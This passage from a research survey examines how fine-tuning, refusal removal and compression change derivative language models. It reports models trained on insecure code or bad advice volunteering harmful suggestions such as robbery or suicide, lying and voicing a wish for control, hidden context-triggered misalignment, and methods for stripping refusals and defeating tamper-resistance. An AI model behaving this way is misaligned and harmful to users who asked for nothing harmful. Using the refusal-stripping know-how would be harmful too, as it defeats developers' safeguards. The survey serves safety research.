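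Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision it discussed politically sensitive topics freely, but when compressed to 8 bits per weight, it refused ten groups of topics it had discussed before, including the events at Tiananmen Square. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that Perplexity's own service had been running a compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Both critical reports came out before then, so they may partly describe the compressed model. Compression doesn't fully explain their findings, though, because it brought refusals back in both languages in the smaller model, while the China Media Project had seen clear improvement in English.

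Compression may undo training because it rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. One participant in *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum discussion of the finding, suggested that Perplexity's training had moved the weights by less than one rounding step. If the permitted values are 0.50 and 0.51, a parent's weight of 0.503 and a copy's weight of 0.504 both become 0.50, and the change disappears.

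This explanation must be incomplete if the original weights are spread evenly between the permitted values. A shift of a tenth of a step then moves about one weight in ten to the next value, so the change survives on average, but with a lot of noise. The change would disappear entirely if the parent's weights were already at permitted values, and one commenter points out that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision. But the model that Rager and colleagues tested was descended from Meta's Llama 3.3, so the point about R1's training doesn't obviously apply to it. Another guess in the discussion is that the training had produced a fragile mechanism for answering, which the noise broke.

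In Rager and colleagues' tests, the smaller model's line of descent changed its behavior on politically sensitive topics about China three times. Llama 3.3 discussed the topics, DeepSeek's derivative of Llama refused them, Perplexity's derivative of that model discussed them again, and compressing Perplexity's model made it refuse once more. Compression therefore hid a real difference between parent and copy, whereas mismatched compression in Fafuła's pilot had created a false one. A tester who saw only the compressed R1 1776 would have concluded that Perplexity's training had hardly worked.

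### Where the remaining answers come from

None of these tests shows whether the uncompressed R1 1776 still has a slant in Chinese. A model can stop refusing to discuss Tiananmen and still describe it in official terms, as the abliterated Qwen did. When asked in Traditional characters what had happened in 1989, it said that people usually call the events the June Fourth incident or "the 1989 turmoil", which is an official name. Its parent had used the same vocabulary the few times it didn't refuse to answer.

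Such habits probably come from the training text. In Ko's sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, terms typical of Beijing's position appeared in 14.5 percent of the Simplified-character documents that mentioned Taiwan and 3.9 percent of the Traditional-character ones. This supports the explanation without proving it, because he couldn't examine either parent's training text. He also found a direction in the Bolt copy's activations that separated the two scripts on questions about Taiwan, but adding it at any strength that left the model working changed the gap by no more than 0.02. Unlike refusal, a bias spread over many passages may have no single direction that controls it.

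Waight, Yang and their colleagues (2026) argue that governments can influence AI systems they do not regulate by shaping the media those systems learn from. The slant can also spread when one model is trained on another's output. Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, trained a model on output from R1. The China Media Project found that this model's answers in both Chinese and English advised keeping an open mind, then stated that Taiwan is part of China.

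Ko's full experiment did not support the idea that removing refusals exposes a stronger bias they had been hiding. Neither copy was more favorable to Beijing overall than its parent. The pilot had suggested otherwise because the Bolt copy switched to "yes" on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. But the parent had been close to undecided on that wording, so a greater tendency to agree was enough to change the answer, and on two other wordings the copy still almost always said no. When a refusal is removed, the model gives the answer that its parent's training had already made likely, altered by side effects that differ between parents. The Bolt copy became more likely to say yes to both sides, while the Qwen copy moved some way towards Taiwan's side.

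## Training that changes a model's wider character

By 2023, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers had shown that a handful of training examples can undo much of a model's safety training. A model that has lost its refusals will help with a poisoning if asked, but that alone is no reason to expect it to suggest one unprompted. In 2025, researchers found that further training can also make a model offer harmful suggestions that nobody asked for, even if the training examples are only about computer programming.

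### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The resulting model wrote insecure code. It also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful or hostile behavior that appears after training on a narrow task.

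Most of the model's answers were still normal. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, including "How do I make a quick buck?", and 6 percent on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but its users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control learned from the same answers as the misaligned model, so the flawed code can't be the whole explanation. The effect also seemed to depend on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

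The second control has held up less well than the first. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the legitimate requests gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the test questions in similar classroom language, and almost never without it. In Nadaf's experiments on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, copies trained on legitimate requests gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5 to 8 percent) than those trained on the original data (1.8 to 5.2 percent).

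### Agreeing to harm and volunteering it

Betley and colleagues tested whether the insecure-code model had simply lost its safety training, as refusal-stripped copies have, by comparing it with a model trained to accept harmful requests. They reported that the two behaved differently. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison at OpenAI in more detail. The comparison used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which is not a modified copy of the released model. OpenAI left refusals out of its post-training and then rewarded it for answering every request.

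The helpful-only model gave misaligned answers to 7 percent of prompts in a test with 44 questions, and these answers came from a few narrow areas. In about half of them, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were insults or reckless instructions that nobody had requested. Training a model to comply can therefore have terrible side effects without making it hostile across the whole range of questions. Wang and colleagues also trained the helpful-only model on bad advice, which made it broadly misaligned, about as much as the same training did to the ordinary GPT-4o.

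Models can also become misaligned while they keep most of their refusals. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, and measured eight kinds of bad behavior on prompts from outside the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a behavior before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the change is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

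A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and 1 is the worst possible result. These are the averages over all the datasets:

| Model | Rise in misaligned behavior (Δ) | Change in refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 points |
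| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 points |

Two of the Gemma models became clearly more misaligned while refusing slightly more often. The refusal figures are averages over very different prompts, so they could hide a fall in refusals on the most dangerous ones. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The model began to give harmful answers to harmless questions, while its answers to openly harmful requests hardly changed.

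A refusal-stripped copy is therefore a different kind of derivative from an emergently misaligned one, because it does more of what its users ask, while the misaligned copy acts against users who asked for nothing harmful. These tests don't establish that the misaligned copy has hostile aims, since they mostly score single answers to short questions and show little about whether it would pursue a harmful goal over many steps.

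### How widely the effect holds

Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. The reward was a single number, so the broad change must be easy to specify.

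Other researchers have produced the effect with much smaller models and with harmless data, such as answers that express unpopular tastes in music. But the size of the effect varies widely. Domingues and colleagues found that training on the insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions when averaged across the eight models, though discriminatory answers to other prompts became more common. They trained each model only once on each dataset, always with the same settings, so stronger training might have had more effect.

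The two newest models in their table, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least. Developers may have become better at preventing the problem, but Qwen3.8-27B's result could also be due to its unusual architecture, since the training method left one of its main components untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. That explanation doesn't apply to Gemma-4-31B, which had a large rise in deception (0.425) despite its low average. Ministral had a high score, but it also lost almost seven points on ordinary tests of ability, so part of that score may reflect damage rather than a change of character.

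### Characters learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into simpler features, and checked which of 2.1 million features became more active after training on bad advice. They then tested the leading candidates by adding them to the model's activations and subtracting them. The feature with the most control over misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o talk like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better.

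Their explanation starts with pretraining. To predict text written by and about all sorts of people, a model has to represent many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the kinds of speaker more likely to give it. Those speakers also have views on other subjects, such as robbery and dictators, so the change spreads to those subjects too.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make this into a general account of AI assistants. On their view, post-training takes one character from the pretrained model's stock, the Assistant, and refines it. Each later training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In symbols,

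P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 99 percent probability to the Assistant being careful and 1 percent to it being malicious. A careful programmer puts an unrequested security flaw in 1 percent of programs, and a malicious one in 50 percent. After one flawed program, the odds of malice rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34 percent. After a second, the probability is about 96 percent. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have written it and the odds would not change, which is how the account explains the classroom control. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows how a narrow lesson could have a broad effect.

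Several experiments support parts of the account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They searched a million pretraining documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model on stories about human characters can give the assistant those characters' traits, even though the stories never mention the assistant.

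Who is speaking also seems to matter. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this without any training, by putting eight pieces of reckless financial advice into the prompt. It reports that about 32 percent of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned when the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, but under 1 percent when it appeared as documents.

Nadaf's experiment is the most direct evidence that the parent already contains what the copy will express. He gave an unmodified Qwen model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay along much the same few directions. Blocking these shared directions during training on bad advice reduced misaligned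 answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

The blocking result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the blocked model didn't learn to give the bad advice either, so it may have stayed harmless only because the training failed. The addition result doesn't have this problem. Nadaf also tested only one parent, a post-trained model, so he can't say whether the directions date from pretraining. Their origin hardly matters when comparing parent and copy, because the directions were in the parent before anyone modified it.

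### The case against a single villain

Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that an evil persona explains too little, because a model with a new and thoroughly evil character would be evil whatever the prompt. They used the parent's activations from before the training to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training examples. The trained copies tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness, compared with −0.07 for the parents.

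Their other results also point to the training data. When they recast advice as computer code without changing its content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. Copies trained on medical and financial advice had changed along similar directions (a cosine of 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (a cosine of −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice even raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

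Li and colleagues also told the parent models to act evil, without any training, and found on average no link between harmfulness and distance from the training examples. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. But the correlation varied widely between models. With the evil instruction, it was −0.66 in the Olmo model, almost the same as the −0.65 after training, and +0.69 in a Gemma model.

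These findings are good evidence against the idea that every bad dataset brings out the same villainous character. They are weaker evidence against characters that appear only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. In one of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

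Both sides give the parent a large role, but they disagree about whether "character" is a helpful name for what it supplies. Li and colleagues can predict where a copy will misbehave from how its parent represents the prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations from the pretrained model or the parent, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

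### Reversing the change

A misaligned model is easy to improve, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o copy that had been trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 percent, though that copy was still more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behavior was still slightly above its original level when the retraining ended.

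Rao and colleagues first saw an even faster recovery in their Qwen model, after only 40 examples of good financial advice. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. The model may have been learning to write longer answers and behaving better as a by-product.

The improvement can also be incomplete in a way that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues followed the insecure-code training with 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Afterwards, the GPT-4o copy gave misaligned answers to 0.1 percent of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the original programming tasks, the rate was 0.41 percent, compared with zero for the unmodified model. Much more misalignment remained when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of training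 on them in sequence. A model trained on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions, but 25 percent of the time with the programming format.

A matched pair can therefore look identical on a standard test and differ sharply when a prompt resembles the copy's training data. The makers of published copies often don't say what they trained on, so a tester wouldn't know which prompts to try.

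### How far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether a trait trained in one subject spreads to others according to a rule. They trained five models, from four families, to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. By "persona" they mean only a consistent pattern of behavior, so their results don't depend on whether the model contains anything like a character. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings, and compared how often each trained copy showed the trait inside and outside the training subject.

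The two rates fell close to a straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. The slope β measures how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it better. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A copy that gives unsafe advice on 50 percent of medical questions would then give it on 31 percent of questions about home repairs, and a copy that gives it on 97.7 percent of medical questions would give it on 76 percent of home-repair questions. If β were 0.3, the two home-repair rates would be 31 and 54 percent.

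When copies were trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the line accounted for 97 percent of the variation among them, measured on the transformed scale. It accounted for at least 90 percent in all 14 combinations of subjects in the main comparison. Models from different parents mostly fell on the same line, including those from one parent with a quite different architecture. The line was less accurate for a parent left out when it was fitted, typically accounting for 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 percent in flattery. One outlier was Olmo, whose unsafe advice spread to medical questions much more slowly than the other models' did after training on extreme sports.

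Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a copy along the line, and it misbehaved less elsewhere because it had learned less. Training only three layers near the output, however, gave a shallower line than training three near the input, in all ten combinations of subjects for unsafe advice and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. For home repairs, the slope was 0.37 instead of 0.63. A copy trained near the output could therefore learn the unsafe medical advice thoroughly and give less unsafe advice on other subjects.

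Flattery, by contrast, spread almost completely to every other subject tested, whichever layers the researchers trained. Nobody yet knows why the depth of the trained layers matters for one trait and not the other. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations worked best in the middle layers and did not reproduce the pattern, so how far training spreads a trait apparently doesn't depend on where the trait is easiest to trigger.

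The shared lines are evidence about diversity among the parents as well as among their copies. If models from different companies respond to the same bad data in nearly the same proportions, someone who wants an unusual derivative may gain less than expected by starting from a different parent. On the persona account, the parents respond alike because they learned their characters from similar text. But two subjects may also be similar enough that any competent model would apply advice about one to the other, and the lines alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

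### A shared repertoire and Hubinger's argument

If the persona account is right, misaligned copies behave very differently from their parents, but the new behavior comes from a stock of personas that the parents already had. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related view, in which even the normal assistant combines traits from many speakers. Developers draw on the same stock when they try to make an assistant curious or thoughtful, a routine part of post-training that *Open Character Training* (2025) calls character training.

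Models that share a stock of traits can still vary a lot. Wang and colleagues found that copies trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while copies trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No copy's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of trained models with the same score on the original eight questions. In a typical pair, the largest difference in any one kind of behavior was 0.28 on their scale, about four times what measurement noise would produce. Even ten traits that could each be strong or weak would allow 1,024 combinations, though many would be hard to tell apart.

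Whether training created a hostile character or selected one makes little difference to someone choosing a model, but it matters more for predicting what derivatives could become. If training selects from characters learned from human writing, the range includes villains, flatterers and cynics, and presumably far fewer characters that no human writer ever imagined. Short fine-tuning would then produce models that differ from each other roughly as characters in books do.

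Hubinger argued that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only points it at a task and leaves its alignment unchanged. That conclusion is wrong for the models in these experiments, since fine-tuning on a few thousand flawed programs produced a copy that often gave users advice against their interests. His picture of the mechanism is more accurate. On the persona account, fine-tuning does locate something the model already contains, but it locates a character, and alignment can change because characters differ in what they try to do.

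A defender of Hubinger can reply that he meant systems with a coherent goal of their own. Marks and colleagues leave open whether something with its own aims lies behind the Assistant, or only a program that simulates characters. If there is such a thing, fine-tuning might change the character without changing those deeper aims, and none of these experiments would detect them. A defender can also point out that copies trained on good answers to the same questions stayed almost exactly as aligned as their parents, so careful developers could still produce equally aligned systems. But the first insecure-code model surprised the people who made it, and even training on answers about taste in music can make a model less aligned, so developers could cause this change without meaning to.

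## Knowledge and capability under further training

Changing what a model knows or can do is usually harder than changing how it behaves. The copy of GPT-4o that suggested robbing a bank had a different character from its parent but no new knowledge about banks. In 2025, OpenAI had a practical reason to find out how much harder it is to change a model's knowledge and capabilities, because it was about to publish a model's weights and could not withdraw them afterward.

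### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that testing a model only as released misses a large part of the risk, because anyone can alter it once its weights are public. They therefore tried to make the most dangerous copies they could of the larger version of gpt-oss, a model with about 120 billion weights that OpenAI was about to release. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning systems to train one copy to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

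Ending the refusals was easy. The copy refused almost no unsafe requests, and it did about as well as before on general benchmarks.

The biology training raised scores substantially on several tests. On one of them, the original model scored zero because it refused every question, and the trained copy scored higher than human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the copy no longer refusing and using a web browser better, neither of which adds biological knowledge to the weights. On another test, the copy scored below the experts even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that test.

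Cybersecurity gives a cleaner measure of skill because the original model refused none of the tests. After training, the score on the hardest set of problems rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In a more realistic set of exercises, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from weak general skills rather than weak security skills. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on approaches that were working. OpenAI had already trained the parent extensively in these general skills, and further training on one subject did little to improve them.

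The researchers compared the copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The copies did worse than o3 on almost all of OpenAI's own tests, but about as well on a set of biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for a model that could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the trained copies did not reach High in either field. OpenAI released the model partly because of these results.

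On most tests, the biology copy also scored slightly higher than the best open models of the time, which came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But the researchers had not given those models the same training, so the comparison understates how capable someone could have made them.

All this suggests that the parent model sets a rough limit on how capable further training can make it. A team with the developer's own tools could train the model to use all its existing abilities without refusing, but added little to those abilities in cybersecurity. The limit may be higher than these results indicate, though. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training sets were small and patchy, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that they did not try further pretraining, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't.

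### Newer parents

This limit applies to one parent model, and later open models have far exceeded it. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could carry out sophisticated hacking tasks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic, where they work, had announced the first model with that ability only five months earlier and restricted access to it. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an open model that matched a closed model from June 2026 in three simulated computer networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

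Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what they measure. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open model is more than half a year behind on cybersecurity. The gap is smaller on general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. By this measure, the best open model was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and the best American open model was 177 days behind.

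Someone who wants a more capable derivative may therefore gain more by waiting a few months for a better parent than by training the current one. Wallace and colleagues warned that if developers compare each new model only with the open models already available, a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming like a large change.

### Hidden knowledge

A refusal hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so removing the refusal is enough to expose it. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success so far.

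*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers, and required each altered model to keep at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge. On harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Early tests on two larger models gave similar results, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93.

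When the researchers dropped the knowledge requirement and looked only for the most harmful answers, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model complies with every request but is probably not very useful.

Five of the 21 models had been trained to resist tampering. The most effective of these defenses lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from 45 percent to about 18 percent. Other defenses worked only against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared developers' reports about their defenses with outside tests. Developers often report that a defense survives thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps (each step is one update of the weights), but in outside tests the best defenses survived several hundred.

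### Missing knowledge

If a model never learned something, further training can't uncover it, and someone has to supply the missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder this is than uncovering existing knowledge. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology, about 8 or 9 percent of the total in the strictest version. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

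The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they scored no better than chance when the test format kept them from comparing the possible answers. The researchers then trained them on the subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. In almost every test, the filtered models were still more resistant to this training than models with any of the other safeguards.

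Further training on harmless text shows the difference between hidden and missing knowledge more clearly. Some of the models had learned the dangerous biology in pretraining, and the researchers had then trained them to scramble their own processing of it. Training these models on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly brought the knowledge back. Training the filtered models on the same articles did not give them the knowledge, because the articles didn't contain it.

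O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot of training. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the models' pretraining data. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing time. They used a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous information, and its creators had spent more than $200,000 making it and its test questions. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the people who built the safeguard, and outside testers have often had to lower figures of this kind.

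The filtered models could still answer well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find and use information missing from its weights. This is less worrying if the passage is easy to find, since a person could find and read it without the model. Scrambling made it harder for models to use such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and a helpful passage together.

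Filtering pretraining data seems to limit what a model knows but not how it behaves. Other researchers have removed rude and hateful text from the data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests almost anywhere. If they are right, a developer can use filtering to keep a model ignorant of a field, but not to prevent it from learning to go along with harmful requests.

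### A model that knows no medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the pretraining text instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one 30th. The filtered models scored no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and were unaffected in other subjects.

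The researchers then trained the models on medical text until each matched an unfiltered model. The model that had never seen medical terms needed 13 times as many tokens as one whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after pretraining. Trying to erase knowledge later apparently leaves much of it in place, as removing a model's refusals leaves its recognition of harm.

A model may not need to understand a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, models pretrained without medical terms refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they still answered ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models learned only to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. These models were bad at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not have taught them to refuse questions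 about infections and answer questions about nerves.

A model can refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. A copy with those refusals stripped out would presumably agree to help and then give nonsensical answers.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology sources. But with refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets these mixed results as a sign that the details of filtering matter, and adds that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly. Halving may be too weak, since a model trained on fifty mentions of a fact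 instead of a hundred will probably still learn it.

### How someone talks and what they know

A harmless experiment shows the difference between manner and facts on a small scale. Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewSim*, tried to make models answer questions as particular public figures would. They made a separate copy of a Qwen model with 8 billion weights for each of 100 people and trained it on that person's past interviews, about 1,375 questions and answers on average. They compared the copies with the unmodified model, and with the same model when its prompt included 100 of the person's answers:

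| | Similarity of personality | Answers that contradict known facts | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 74.8% | 14.7% | 74.4% |
| Interview answers in the prompt | 74.8% | 13.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained on the interviews | 77.8% | 16.6% | 79.0% |

A judge model measured personality by rating the answers on five broad traits and comparing those ratings with ratings of the person's real answers. Two sets of real interviews with the same person agree about 89 percent of the time, so 77.8 percent agreement represents about a fifth of the possible improvement.

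Li and colleagues conclude that training captured how people communicate but not what they know. However, the trained copies did best at picking the right fact from a list (last column of the table), so they had evidently learned some facts. They got more wrong when they spoke freely, possibly because people talk about their own lives in confident detail, and a copy that imitates this will make up the details it lacks.

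The differences are small, and training on more people at once made the results worse. A single copy trained on all 1,000 people in the collection fell to 61.4 percent on personality and contradicted known facts in 18.2 percent of its answers.

### What more examples can teach

The idea that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining has critics, and they have good evidence. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

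P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Each further gain takes more examples than the last, but accuracy kept rising over the range tested.

They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after the first 100 examples, as supporters of the hypothesis would expect, but reasoning mistakes kept declining as the number of examples grew into the thousands.

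It is easy to mistake a model's style for skill. Researchers trained one Llama model on 1,000 examples of good general conversation and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The conversational model solved 14.7 percent of the test problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the conversational model's 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics model's less than 1 percent. Anyone who relies on a judge model to compare a parent with its copy could make the same mistake.

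Further training can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained a Llama model on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended. To check that it could use the new facts and not just repeat them, they asked questions that needed one more step, such as who the father of a singer in the news was. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12 to 37 percent, and from 27 to 55 percent for a version that had first learned to reason in steps. That version scored 71 percent without training on the news when the event was in the prompt. Invented details about the events remained a major source of errors.

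Different starting points probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and OpenAI's, where more training in cybersecurity did almost nothing. Raghavendra and colleagues began with pretrained models because released ones were likely to have had a lot of similar training already. OpenAI began with a model that had been through extensive post-training, which leaves little to add. This fits what Vergara-Browne and colleagues found about program length. Most derivatives start from released parents, so further training should improve them less than it would a pretrained model.

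More training also did not help weaker models overtake stronger ones. In the tests of smaller models from different families, the model that started out better at a task stayed ahead as the researchers added training examples.

A developer who needs more examples can have a stronger model write them, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek used it to turn Meta's Llama into a reasoning model, but distillation doesn't always pass on skill. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3 and saw no improvement in cybersecurity, even when gpt-oss had first rephrased the solutions.

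### What each change costs

To call a model's knowledge or skill fixed can therefore only mean that it is expensive to change. The table puts the main properties in rough order of cost, starting with the cheapest:

| What changes | What it took |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals | An edit of about 8 kilobytes, by the rough calculation for an 8-billion-weight model |
| Format of answers | About 100 examples |
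| Character across many subjects | 6,000 examples of insecure code, and about 120 of secure code to undo most of the effect |
| Particular facts | Training on 100 news events, for 55% accuracy on questions that used them |
| A skill the parent has barely practiced | 1,000 examples for 46.5% accuracy in school mathematics, with more gains from further examples |
| A skill the parent's developer has already trained hard | No clear gain in cybersecurity, even with OpenAI's own training systems |
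| A whole field missing from pretraining | More than 300 million tokens of specialist text |

The rows measure difficulty in different units and on different models, so neighboring rows could easily change places. The same property can also be easy to change in one parent and hard to change in another. Morris and colleagues improved a Qwen model's school mathematics with a 26-byte change, far smaller than the edit for refusals, probably because the model could already do most of it. The difficulty seems to depend less on the kind of property than on how much of it the parent already has.

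The figure in the last row is the least certain. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens, so filling the gap completely may take many more. It might also take fewer with better text.

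## Whether related models make the same mistakes

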